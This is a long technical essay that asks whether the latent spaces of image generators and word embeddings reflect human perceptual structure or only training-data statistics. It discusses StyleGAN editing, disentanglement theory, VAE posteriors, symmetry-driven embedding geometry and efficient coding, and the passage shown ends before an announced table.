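# Do the latent spaces of generative models reflect perceptual structure or only training-data statistics?

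## Latent spaces and the two explanations of their order

An image generator makes each picture from a latent code, which is a list of numbers. The set of all such codes is the model's latent space. Latent spaces are often ordered, so that nearby codes tend to give similar pictures and moving in certain directions changes one nameable feature, such as the lighting or a person's age. One common explanation is that this order matches perceptual structure, meaning the way people see images as alike, different or of the same kind. The other is that it reflects training statistics, meaning the frequencies and correlations in the images the model learned from.

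Ageing a face is a simple example. StyleGAN2, a face generator, turns 512 numbers into a realistic portrait of a person who does not exist. Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, looked for one direction in this space that makes faces older. They took 1,336 photographs of people of known age, half of them under 18 and half over 25, and found a latent code for each photograph. Then they fitted a linear regression that predicts age from the 512 numbers. The regression's coefficients, scaled to length one, form a vector λ̂, and the edit is an addition:

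w₁ = w₀ + s·λ̂

Here w₀ is the code of the original face, w₁ is the code of the edited face and s is the size of the step. The face looks older when s is positive and younger when it is negative. The same vector works for all faces, but not equally well. Apparent age rises unevenly with s, especially for the youngest and oldest faces, and after large steps face recognition software no longer matches the edited face to the original.

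StyleGAN2 learned from photographs without age labels, so the direction was in its latent space before Luevano and colleagues used labels to find it.

### How the models make an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image came from the training set. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can hardly tell its images from real ones. After that, one pass through the generator produces an image.

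*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which has two latent spaces. A small mapping network converts a random code z from the input space Z into a code w in an intermediate space W, which contains the age direction described above. The code w sets the strength of visual features at every layer of the generator. The coarse layers control pose and face shape, and the finest layers mainly control the colour scheme. Separate noise inputs determine details such as the placement of individual hairs.

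In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each real image into a code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces both the difference between the original and rebuilt images and the gap between the distribution of codes and a standard normal distribution. Narrowing that gap allows a random draw from the normal distribution to serve as a code for a new image.

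Most current image generators use latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It starts with an autoencoder much like a VAE, except that the code is a grid. In an example from *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), an image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a 32 × 32 grid with eight numbers at each position, 24 times fewer numbers than in the original image. A second network learns to remove noise from such grids. To generate an image, the model starts with a grid of pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, the text prompt, converted into vectors (the text embedding), guides the network through cross-attention, which lets each grid position draw on the words relevant to it. The decoder then turns the clean grid into pixels in a single pass.

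In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) compared the candidates for a diffusion model's latent space against four assumptions carried over from GANs and VAEs: every code gives a plausible image, neighbouring codes give similar images, distance between codes reflects perceived similarity, and changing a code visibly changes the image. None of the candidates met all four.

Any starting noise gives a plausible picture, but a fairly small change to the noise can give an entirely different one. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work that found smooth transitions between noise codes. The text-to-image models Schaerf tested were trained on far more varied images, which may explain the difference. In the text embedding, the midpoint between a dog and an astronomer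 on a horse gave the interior of a room. The VAE latents keep the layout of the picture so closely that *Generative modelling in latent space* calls them "advanced pixels". They hold local colour and texture but little about what the picture shows.

The latent space most similar to W is the bottleneck of the denoising network, the narrow middle layer that Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed as a latent space in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*. Haas and colleagues searched without labels for the directions in which bottleneck codes vary most, and found age, pose, gender and smile among them. When they swapped the bottleneck codes of two faces, the faces swapped gender but kept their backgrounds, because other connections in the network bypass the bottleneck. Findings about one latent space are therefore weak evidence about the others, even within a single model.

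Some recent models have no autoencoder. *PixelDiT2* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that denoises pixels directly, and reports that such models still produce lower-quality images than the best latent models, though the gap is shrinking. Pixel-space models have noise codes and internal layers, but no VAE latents.

### What perceptual structure means

Perceptual structure has to be measurable in people, or else any latent direction with a name would count. Experimenters can measure it in four ways. Similarity ratings record how alike people find pairs of images. Detection thresholds give the smallest change that observers reliably notice, which varies greatly with content. *Generative modelling in latent space* points out that people overlook a redrawn patch of grass but immediately notice a change of the same size in a dog's eyes. Category boundaries are the points in a gradual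 series, say from blue to green, where people switch from one answer to the other. Characteristic errors are mistakes that most observers share, such as accepting a scene whose shadows are physically impossible.

The age direction passes a weak test under this definition because viewers can agree on what changes. A stronger match would require that equal steps look equally large, or that the point where viewers stop saying "young" falls at a special place along the path. Luevano and colleagues did not test either of these. They measured apparent age with an age-estimation network, so the unevenness they found is in the network's estimates rather than in people's judgments.

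### The latent metric

Comparing steps in latent space with human thresholds requires a measure of how much the image changes with each step. The latent metric supplies one. For a small step δ away from a code z,

squared image change ≈ δᵀHδ

The step δ is a column of numbers, one for each number in the code (512 in W), and δᵀ is the same list written as a row. H is a table with 512 rows and 512 columns. The product δᵀHδ is a single number, the squared distance between the images before and after the step. Each diagonal entry of H gives the effect of changing one number in the code alone, and the other entries show how changes to two numbers reinforce or cancel each other. H depends on z, so the same step can change the image more in one part of the space than in another.

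Computing H starts with describing each image by a list of features. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the numbers in the code. A small step δ in the code changes the features by Jδ. The squared length of that change is (Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀJᵀJδ, so H = JᵀJ. Suppose the code has only two numbers, and H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 in the first number moves the image by a distance of 1, while the same step in the second moves it by 0.1.

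In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) computed H for a range of GANs. In each GAN, a few directions produced most of the image change, and H differed by five to ten orders of magnitude between the strongest and weakest directions. They then showed 185 online participants the effects of steps in four of the models. For the ten strongest directions, 93.5% reported seeing a change, compared with 48.5% for the ten weakest, even though the steps along the strong directions were five to ten times shorter. H therefore roughly predicts what people can see. It was less useful for identifying special directions. With the longer steps, 89.8% still saw changes along random directions outside the strongest fifteen, and participants found these changes about as easy to describe as those along the strongest directions.

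H also depends on the image distance used to compute it, as Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. A metric based on raw pixels fits human vision poorly. For example, shifting a striped shirt sideways by one stripe's width changes many pixels but hardly alters how the shirt looks. Features from an ordinary image classifier can change strongly when an image changes too little for people to see. Wang and Ponce used LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a vision network's responses and was tuned to human similarity judgments. That is a sensible choice, but it builds human judgments into the metric. Agreement between an LPIPS-based metric and human similarity ratings is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since some of it comes from LPIPS and would appear with almost any generator.

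### Where the order can come from

The order in a latent space can be both perceptual and statistical, because "perceptual" describes what the order matches and "statistical" describes where it came from. If a generator learned only from photographs, any match with human vision must have come from those photographs or from the design of the network.

Descriptions of the autoencoders in latent diffusion show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes their geometry as anchored to the statistical structure of the visual signal. Rombach and colleagues call the same kind of space perceptually equivalent to the image. Both descriptions are fair, since training penalises errors in both pixels and perceptual features. It is more useful to ask which of several sources produced a given regularity than to choose between the two explanations.

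One source is the quirks of a particular dataset. Karras and colleagues illustrate this with a training set that contains no long-haired men. Codes in Z follow a fixed normal distribution, and every region of it has to produce an acceptable face, so the space bends to close the gap where long-haired men would have been. W has no fixed distribution, so it can undo some of this bending. Some correlations in a dataset, however, also hold outside it. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) found age entangled with eyeglasses, and older people do wear glasses more often.

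Natural image statistics are regularities that nearly all photographs share. For example, fine detail carries much less energy than broad patches of light and dark, with power falling roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. Human vision developed in a world with these regularities, and theories of efficient coding derive its sensitivities from them. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) treats human judgments of naturalness as comparisons with expectations that people acquire through visual experience. On this account, a generator and a viewer resemble each other because they learned from similar material.

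Photographs show physical scenes. Moving a lamp changes the shading of an entire face in a coordinated way, and a model that can represent the lamp's position with one number has much less detail to encode. Wang and Ponce found that GANs trained on two different face collections both had strong directions for head orientation, gender and age, which is evidence that these directions are not a quirk of either collection. But the finding does not distinguish the physical explanation from the statistical one, because they suggest that these changes may simply account for much of the pixel variation among faces.

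Human input enters generative models in other ways besides labels and captions. Losses such as LPIPS bring human similarity judgments into the autoencoder's training. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the usual encoder with a pretrained vision network. One of the networks it considers, SigLIP, was trained on images paired with text, so human descriptions help shape the latent space before the generator's training begins.

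The design of the network can also impose order. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, describes a training penalty that favours smooth mappings from codes to images, so that model's smoothness is partly designed. But in BigGAN, another image generator, the concentration of image change in a few strong directions came largely from training. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the trained weights, the change spread more evenly over the directions.

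These sources make different predictions:

| Source of order | What should alter the order | Expected match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of one dataset | Training on another collection, or removing the odd correlation | Little, unless viewers have learned the same correlation |
| Natural image statistics | Training on images with unnatural statistics; a new set of ordinary photographs should change little | Good for detection thresholds, even without labels or captions |
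| Physical scenes | Training on rendered scenes that obey different physical rules | Good where people judge the scene correctly, poor where they share an error |
| Human input | Removing the labels, captions or human-tuned losses | Best for the judgments and categories that went into training |
| Network design | Changing the network and keeping the data | No particular match |

Errors that generators share with people are especially useful for telling whether a model has learned the physics of scenes or the statistics of images. A model that had recovered the physical scene should get reflections and shadows right even where people don't care about them. Generators often get them wrong, and *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* reports that generators' sensitivities to shadows and lighting resemble those of human observers. This favours the statistical explanation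 over the physical one, at least for lighting.

Natural image statistics and human input are harder to separate, because modern text-to-image models are trained on plenty of both. Face GANs trained without captions separate them better, but people still chose and cropped the photographs and aligned the faces before training.

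## What the training distribution fixes and what it leaves open

The training distribution does not fully determine a generator's latent space. Two generators can produce the same images with the same probabilities and still arrange their codes differently. In one, a single number in the code might control age, while in the other every number changes both age and lighting. Both arrangements fit the training photographs equally well, so any preference for one must come from something else, such as the network's design or its training objective.

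### Rotating a latent space

Take a generator g whose code has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which follow independent standard normal distributions. Suppose that raising z₁ makes a face older and raising z₂ makes the picture brighter. The probability density of a code is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the code's distance from the origin. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees preserves all such distances, so the rotated codes u have the same distribution as before:

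u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

A second generator g′ can undo the rotation and then apply g:

g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₂ − u₁)/√2)

Random codes fed to g′ give exactly the same distribution of faces as random codes fed to g. But each u axis changes both age and brightness. Raising u₁ by 1 raises z₁ by 0.71 and lowers z₂ by 0.71, so the face becomes older and darker. Raising u₂ by 1 makes it older and brighter.

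Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each of its numbers tracks a single attribute. The theorem shows that for any code distribution that has a density and consists of two or more independent numbers, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps of the latent space onto itself that leave the distribution unchanged but make every new number depend on every old one. This holds even for distributions that, unlike the normal distribution, change when rotated. If codes are spread evenly over a square, for example, one can stretch each number until it is normally distributed, rotate, and squeeze the result back into the square. Applying such a map before the generator does not change the distribution of images, so a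 method that learns only from images cannot distinguish the original generator from the altered one. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one of them, it is entangled with respect to the other.

A plain rotation preserves the age direction. In the rotated space, a diagonal step that raises u₁ and u₂ equally still changes age alone, and a regression on labelled faces would find that diagonal as easily as the original axis. The age direction that Luevano and colleagues found in StyleGAN2 is likewise a weighted mix of 512 numbers.

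Other maps preserve the normal distribution but bend straight lines. For example, a map could rotate each code around the origin by an angle that grows with the code's distance from it. The straight line of increasing age would then become a spiral. The generator would make the same faces as before, but no single vector would age them all. So the image distribution does not even guarantee that an attribute such as age varies along a straight line, although StyleGAN2's smoothness penalty would discourage a strong twist.

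*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem, which covers arbitrary data, does not account for structure that real image-forming processes may have, and that some models may naturally settle on the separated solution. Locatello and colleagues tested how reliably this happens by training more than 12,000 VAE-based models on seven datasets with known factors of variation. They used six training objectives, six strengths of regularisation for each, and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and objective and strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed. Models with the same data and objective therefore ended up with differently arranged codes, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good runs without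 labels. An alignment that changes with the seed is poor evidence about either the training distribution or human vision.

### Why VAEs often separate attributes anyway

Some of those runs did separate the attributes well, which is odd if rotating the latent space leaves the objective unchanged. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the effect to a computational convenience. A VAE's encoder maps an image to a distribution over codes, with a mean and a noise level for each number in the code. The standard encoder treats the noise in different numbers as uncorrelated. This is called a diagonal posterior because the noise's covariance matrix is zero everywhere off its diagonal. With an unrestricted covariance matrix, the loss would be the same for every rotation of the latent space, but with a diagonal posterior it depends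 on the rotation.

To see how, take the matrix J from the latent metric, with pixel values as the features. Its column cⱼ is the image change from moving number j alone. Noise of size σⱼ in each number then adds an expected reconstruction error of about

σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖² + …

The encoder cannot remove the noise, because the part of the loss that keeps the codes close to a normal distribution adds a penalty proportional to −log σⱼ² for each number in the code. This limits the total precision, and the loss is lowest when the numbers with large effects on the image are encoded most precisely.

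Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder that turns two numbers into three pixels:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

The squared lengths of its columns are 16 + 9 + 25 = 50 and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the noise adds an error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². If the penalty fixes the product σₓσᵧ at some value p, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3)·p, or about 24.5p. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error is about 52.4p. Both codes rebuild the same images when there is no noise, but the rotated code's smallest error with noise is more than twice as large. The best rotation makes the two columns perpendicular and reduces the smallest error to about 23.2p.

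Perpendicular columns make JᵀJ diagonal, so training pushes the latent metric H towards a diagonal matrix, at least when H measures change in pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) similarly finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, but it finds one set for the whole dataset, whereas a VAE can find a different set around each image. The effect also needs attributes of unequal strength. If two perpendicular attributes change the pixels by equal amounts, every rotation gives the same error, so the loss does not favour directions that separate them.

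Removing the diagonal restriction directly tests this account. Rolínek and colleagues measured disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1 using dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes that vary in form, size, orientation and position. A β-VAE, which gives extra weight β to keeping the codes near the normal distribution, scored 0.33. The same model with a full covariance matrix scored 0.12, little better than the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) similarly reports that disentanglement on dSprites increased with β when the posterior covariance was diagonal but not when it was full.

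A third test rules out the most popular alternative explanation, that VAEs separate attributes because training makes the numbers in the code statistically independent. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the diagonal posterior with a more flexible one that can match the normal distribution better. If independence were responsible, this should have improved the separation. They scored the models by the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more the most informative number in the code reveals about an attribute than the second most informative one. The MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes with one coloured object in a room, and from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites.

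The axes of a VAE tend to follow perpendicular directions of pixel change, which may or may not match attributes that people would name. In 3DShapes, wall colour and floor colour affect different pixels, so their effects are almost guaranteed to be perpendicular. But in images of faces, ageing turns hair grey and dyeing changes the same pixels, so the two effects overlap even though people can easily think of age and hair colour separately.

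### Changing the statistics and keeping the attributes

If pixel variance decides where the axes go, a small change to the images should be able to move the axes without changing the attributes. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. They trained a β-VAE many times on the same dataset and kept the runs that separated the attributes best and worst. Both could rebuild the images. They then trained a network to add a faint pattern to each picture, computed from that picture's attributes, that made the images easier to rebuild from the worst run's entangled codes and harder to rebuild from the best run's separated ones. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D (another name for 3DShapes), where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Finally, they trained new models from scratch on the altered pictures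 and, as a control, others on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size.

| Model and dataset | MIG, original | MIG, altered | MIG, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, Shapes3D | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Slow-VAE, Shapes3D | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL, Shapes3D | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE, dSprites | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE, dSprites | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| PCL, dSprites | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

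The evidence is clear on Shapes3D, where the designed patterns lowered the β-VAE's score almost to the plain autoencoder's 0.06, while random noise did no harm. Slow-VAE's score also fell, although its training uses the additional assumption that attributes change little from one moment to the next, which is supposed to make them recoverable. Retuning the models helped only when they began to ignore some attributes altogether. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score to 0.14 and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small variance among dSprites images, which lets noise hide the weaker attributes.

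PCL, which is not a VAE, learns from the order in which images appear in a sequence. It recovered the attributes about as well from the altered pictures as from the originals, which shows that the alterations did not destroy the attributes.

This experiment comes close to testing perceptual structure separately from pixel statistics. Each altered picture still shows the same object with the same size and colour, so a viewer would presumably describe it the same way, although Zietlow and colleagues did not test this with viewers. Changing the pixel statistics nevertheless removed the separated axes. So for VAEs trained on simple rendered scenes, separated axes result from local pixel variance that happens to line up with nameable attributes. The result is weaker evidence about semantic directions in general, because MIG drops whenever an attribute spreads over several axes, even if one straight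 direction still controls it. Zietlow and colleagues also leave open whether real photographs have the local structure that helps in the standard datasets.

The loss that compares original and rebuilt images matters as much as the data. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) describes a dataset built so that pixel-by-pixel differences no longer reflect differences in the underlying attributes. Leading VAEs failed to separate those attributes. Replacing the pixel loss with one that reflected them restored the separation, though choosing such a loss requires knowing the attributes in advance. The paper concludes that disentanglement is "largely accidental". None of these experiments tested whether human similarity judgments affect the latent axes of autoencoders trained with LPIPS, but they could, because training would then favour directions that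 are perpendicular in LPIPS features.

This explanation does not apply to StyleGAN, because GANs have no encoder and no posterior. Normalizing flows, networks that can run backwards and so give every image exactly one code, also lack the mechanism. Simon and colleagues show that a flow's training loss contains the same pressure towards independence as a VAE's, but standard flows still do not separate attributes.

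### Assumptions that leave only one answer

Simon and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity disappears under certain conditions, mainly that attributes have perpendicular effects on the image at every point, which the diagonal posterior encourages. If the attributes are also statistically independent, at most one is normally distributed, and some technical smoothness conditions hold, the attributes are fixed up to their order and the scale on which each is measured. The limit on normal distributions excludes the rotation example, because two normally distributed attributes with perpendicular effects of equal strength stay perpendicular and independent after any rotation.

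Real attributes are often correlated, as hair length and gender are. Simon and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, which allows correlated attributes as long as every combination of their values can occur. They give the example of a ball's position on a rectangular field. Length and width coordinates can describe the position, and so can distance and angle from the centre. In both systems, changing one number moves the ball perpendicular to the direction in which changing the other moves it. However, the ball can be further from the centre towards a corner than towards a side, so not every distance can occur with every angle. Only the length and width coordinates can take all combinations of values, so the theorem singles out that system.

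In experiments with 720 flows on synthetic data, standard flows fitted the data well but failed to recover the attributes. Flows with an added penalty for effects that are not perpendicular often came close to full recovery, whether or not the attributes were correlated. This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows any generator, and it shows what one has to assume about the generator for the theorem not to apply.

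Both assumptions are doubtful for photographs of people. Karras and colleagues explained the bending of Z using a training set without long-haired men, in which some combinations never occur. Greying and hair dye break the perpendicularity condition, at least in pixels. Simon and colleagues argue that perpendicular effects are closer than statistical independence to the way people tell concepts apart. This seems right for hair length and gender, but they offer no measurements of human judgments to support it.

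### Circles and spheres from co-occurrence

The impossibility result concerns which attribute belongs to which axis. It does not apply to the shape that a group of codes forms, because rotating the space does not change a shape such as a circle. The training data provably determine such shapes in one class of models, word embeddings, which assign each word a vector learned from the words that appear near it.

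Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table M with one row and one column for each word:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their overall frequencies. An entry of M is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. Karkada and others showed earlier that training a standard embedding model amounts, to a good approximation, to finding the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every word.

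Now take six items evenly spaced on a ring, and let the association between two items d places apart be cos(60°·d). The first row of M is 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and every later row is the same list shifted by one place. Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, two lists are enough to build the whole table:

c = (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5)

s = (0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87)

Each entry of M is Mᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ + sᵢsⱼ. The squares of the entries in each of c and s add up to 3, and the products of matching entries add up to 0, so c and s are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 3 and the other four eigenvalues are zero. Scaling c and s to length one and then multiplying by √3 gives back c and s. Item k, counting from zero, therefore has coordinates (cos 60°k, sin 60°k), and the six items form a regular hexagon on a circle. If the two eigenvalues differed, the circle would be an ellipse.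 The circle appears because the association between two items depends only on how far apart they are, not because the training procedure specifies a ring.

Karkada and colleagues prove this for any association of that kind. Real associations rarely follow a pure cosine, and their other components add faster waves (cos 2θ and sin 2θ, then cos 3θ and so on) that bend the circle out of its plane. When association falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years in Wikipedia, the faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so the plain circle dominates. A sequence that does not wrap around, such as historical years, gives an open curve. In embeddings learned from Wikipedia, that curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years. The overall curve comes from a regularity of time that any large body of text would share.

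The geometry can also arise from indirect associations between words. Karkada and colleagues edited the Wikipedia statistics so that each pair of months co-occurred only as often as chance would predict. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their associations with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to produce it. Adding only ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was sufficient, while adding number words was not. So the circle reflects the time of year, a variable in the world that affects word use across much of the vocabulary.

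*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of a sphere. The reasoning is similar to the ring example. Three coordinates, x, y and z, describe each star's direction in the sky, and the cosine of the angle between two stars is x₁x₂ + y₁y₂ + z₁z₂. If association in text followed that cosine, and the stars were evenly spread, M would have three equal eigenvalues and the embedding would be a sphere. Other associations that depend only on the angle add further patterns in groups of five, seven and so on.

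Storan and colleagues compared predicted with actual positions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match:

| Items | Source | Main predicted shape | Mean cosine | With labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | Circle | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Major and minor chords | 371 Bach chorales | Two interleaved circles | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Stars and constellations | Four stargazing guides | Sphere | 0.55 | 0.22 |
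| Stars and constellations | Activity inside Mistral Large 2, a language model | Sphere | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The shuffled scores matter because the method itself produces part of each match. Storan and colleagues used the data they were trying to explain to estimate how association falls off with distance, and they rotated the prediction to fit as well as possible. "May" is usually a verb, and the score for the months was 0.90 before they filtered out most of those uses.

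The symmetry exists in Bach's chords, where associations depend mostly on the musical relation between two chords and not on the key. Averaging over all equivalent pairs still accounts for 82% of the variance in M. The leading circles reproduce the circle of fifths, which music theorists use to arrange keys by closeness.

The stars are the weakest case. Storan and colleagues used only the four of 24 astronomy books in which association already correlated with position in the sky, so the selection favoured their prediction. The Wikipedia sample, which was 130 times larger, showed almost no such correlation, since most uses of the star names have nothing to do with the sky. Simulations suggest that a score of about 0.55 is normal for a sample as small as the four books, and that 32 to 64 times as much text would bring it to the language model's score.

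The circle of fifths looks like perceptual structure, and a table of chord co-occurrences is enough to produce it. Karkada and colleagues suggest that co-occurrences also explain the colour wheels that other researchers have found in language models trained only on text, though they did not test colour. A latent space can therefore match human perception even if the model does not process images as people do, or at all. Human perception can still be part of the cause, because composers chose those chords by ear and people who write about colours can see them. Captions could carry such regularities into an image generator in the same way.

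### What a proof for image generators would need

These proofs concern word-embedding models. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside a large language model, and Storan and colleagues did the same for the stars, but both findings are observations that don't follow from the theorems. Neither study covers image generators.

The nearest counterpart for images is the linear VAE. Zietlow and colleagues prove that its axes match those of PCA, which are the eigenvectors of a table of correlations between pixels. In photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on the distance between them, so the argument from the ring applies almost unchanged and the eigenvectors are approximately sine waves. The same kind of analysis, applied to colour channels instead of positions, is relevant to the opponent colour axes in image autoencoders. But sine waves are very different from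 attributes such as age or smiling, and real generators are highly nonlinear.

A proof for those generators would first need a replacement for M. A word recurs thousands of times in a corpus, while a photograph usually appears once, so the theory would have to specify which image statistics a generator's codes represent. The proof would then need an attribute with a measurable symmetry. Age has two ends and no obvious symmetry, but hue is a natural candidate because it forms a ring. Skies, leaves and skin tend to have particular hues, however, so someone would have to check how far the associations between hues depend only on their separation, as Storan and colleagues did for chords.

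The hardest part would be to show that training selects one arrangement of the codes. The twist described earlier can turn a circle of codes into some other closed curve without changing the generator's images. Many word embeddings have a similar ambiguity. They learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and stretching the first set doesn't change the loss if the second set undoes it, so a circle could equally well be an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues get a definite shape by assuming that the two sets start out as rotated copies of each other. If training does select one arrangement in image generators, separately trained models should show the same shapes, so agreement between models is a useful test.

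In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a result directly about images, but only for discrete concepts such as a dog's breed or the shape of its ears. They assume that each image comes from a combination of discrete concepts and continuous quantities such as lighting and viewing angle, and that all of this information can be recovered from the image. For each combination of concepts, varying the continuous quantities produces a connected set of possible images. Sets for different combinations never touch, so the distribution of images determines which set an image belongs to. To separate the individual concepts, they also require that the parts of the image affected by one concept never lie entirely within the parts affected by another. Ears and eyes meet this condition, but whether a photograph is black and white does not, because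 that affects every pixel, including those of the ears.

Kong and colleagues confirmed the theorem on synthetic data. They also suggest that in latent diffusion, removing heavy noise determines high-level concepts and removing light noise determines details. The theorem applies to a model that fits the image distribution perfectly and meets all the conditions, and nobody has shown that a trained diffusion model does so. Such a model would recover the causes that produced the images, which don't have to match the categories people use. For example, two breeds that most people cannot tell apart would still lie on separate sheets.

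## Distances derived from image statistics and human discrimination

People's ability to tell two images apart may depend on how common such images are. Under the efficient coding hypothesis, which Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow put forward in the 1950s and early 1960s, the visual system should be most sensitive to differences among the images people see most often, because its capacity is finite and its signals are noisy. If so, a model of image statistics should predict which changes people notice without any human labels. A latent space could then match human discrimination simply because the generator and human vision adapted to similar images.

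The simplest case has a single quantity, such as the grey level x of a patch. Let p(x) be the frequency of each level and S(x) the response of the visual system. How different two nearby levels look depends on the slope of S, and theories of efficient coding tie that slope to frequency:

S′(x) ∝ p(x)^γ

A system with γ = 1 uses every response equally often, while one with γ = 1/3 keeps the average error low when responses are imprecise. If mid-grey is eight times as common as near-white, a small change to mid-grey should be eight times as noticeable as the same change to near-white with γ = 1, and twice as noticeable with γ = 1/3.

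### Sensitivity near probable images

Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation Between Statistical Learning and Perceptual Distances*, tested this relation on whole images. They added faint noise to small colour photographs and calculated a perceptual distance's sensitivity at each photograph by dividing the distance between the clean and noisy versions by the size of the pixel change. They took each photograph's log-probability from PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts images pixel by pixel. The Spearman correlation (which compares rank orders) between sensitivity and log-probability was 0.63 for MS-SSIM, a formula that compares local structure at several scales, and 0.51 for NLPD, which imitates early stages of vision. Both correlations weakened as the noise grew. The NLPD result is not fully independent evidence, because its designers fitted it to remove redundancy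 between neighbouring pixels, which built image statistics into the distance.

A follow-up, *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues, 2023), covered five distances and 48,046 photographs. A quadratic formula in the log-probability of the noisy image predicted sensitivity with an average correlation of 0.73. Adding the photograph's contrast raised this to 0.79, and the correlation was still 0.77 with a single set of weights for all five distances. However, these are the sensitivities of computed distances, which stand in for human observers because nobody could measure human thresholds for so many images.

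The follow-up also included a small test in which six people each made 435 comparisons between two pairs of images, choosing the pair that looked more alike. One person's scores correlated at about 0.92 with the combined scores of the other five. The perceptual distances correlated with the human scores at 0.7 to 0.8, and the formulas based on image statistics did about as well. That is impressive for formulas with three or four weights, but Hepburn and colleagues fitted those weights to perceptual distances, some of which had been tuned partly on human judgments.

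The formulas did worse on artificial patterns. People's response to a bright patch levels off as the patch gets brighter, but the predicted response kept rising linearly. Human sensitivity to faint stripes peaks at about three cycles per degree of visual angle, while the predicted peak was at one. PixelCNN++ may be unreliable on such patterns because it was trained on photographs.

The correlation on photographs could also arise because clutter lowers both probability and sensitivity, without any direct link between the two. Noise is harder to see on gravel than on a smooth sky, an effect called masking. PixelCNN++ also assigns higher probability to smooth images, which is one reason raw likelihood is a poor measure of plausibility. Probability was more informative than contrast for four of the five distances, which is some evidence against this explanation, but contrast is only a crude measure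 of clutter.

### Distances inside autoencoders

In their 2021 study, Hepburn and colleagues also asked whether an autoencoder acquires the same kind of sensitivity from its training data. They used compression autoencoders, which encode each input in a limited number of bits, and began with artificial two-dimensional points whose density is known exactly. The table gives the Spearman correlation of three quantities with the density at each point.

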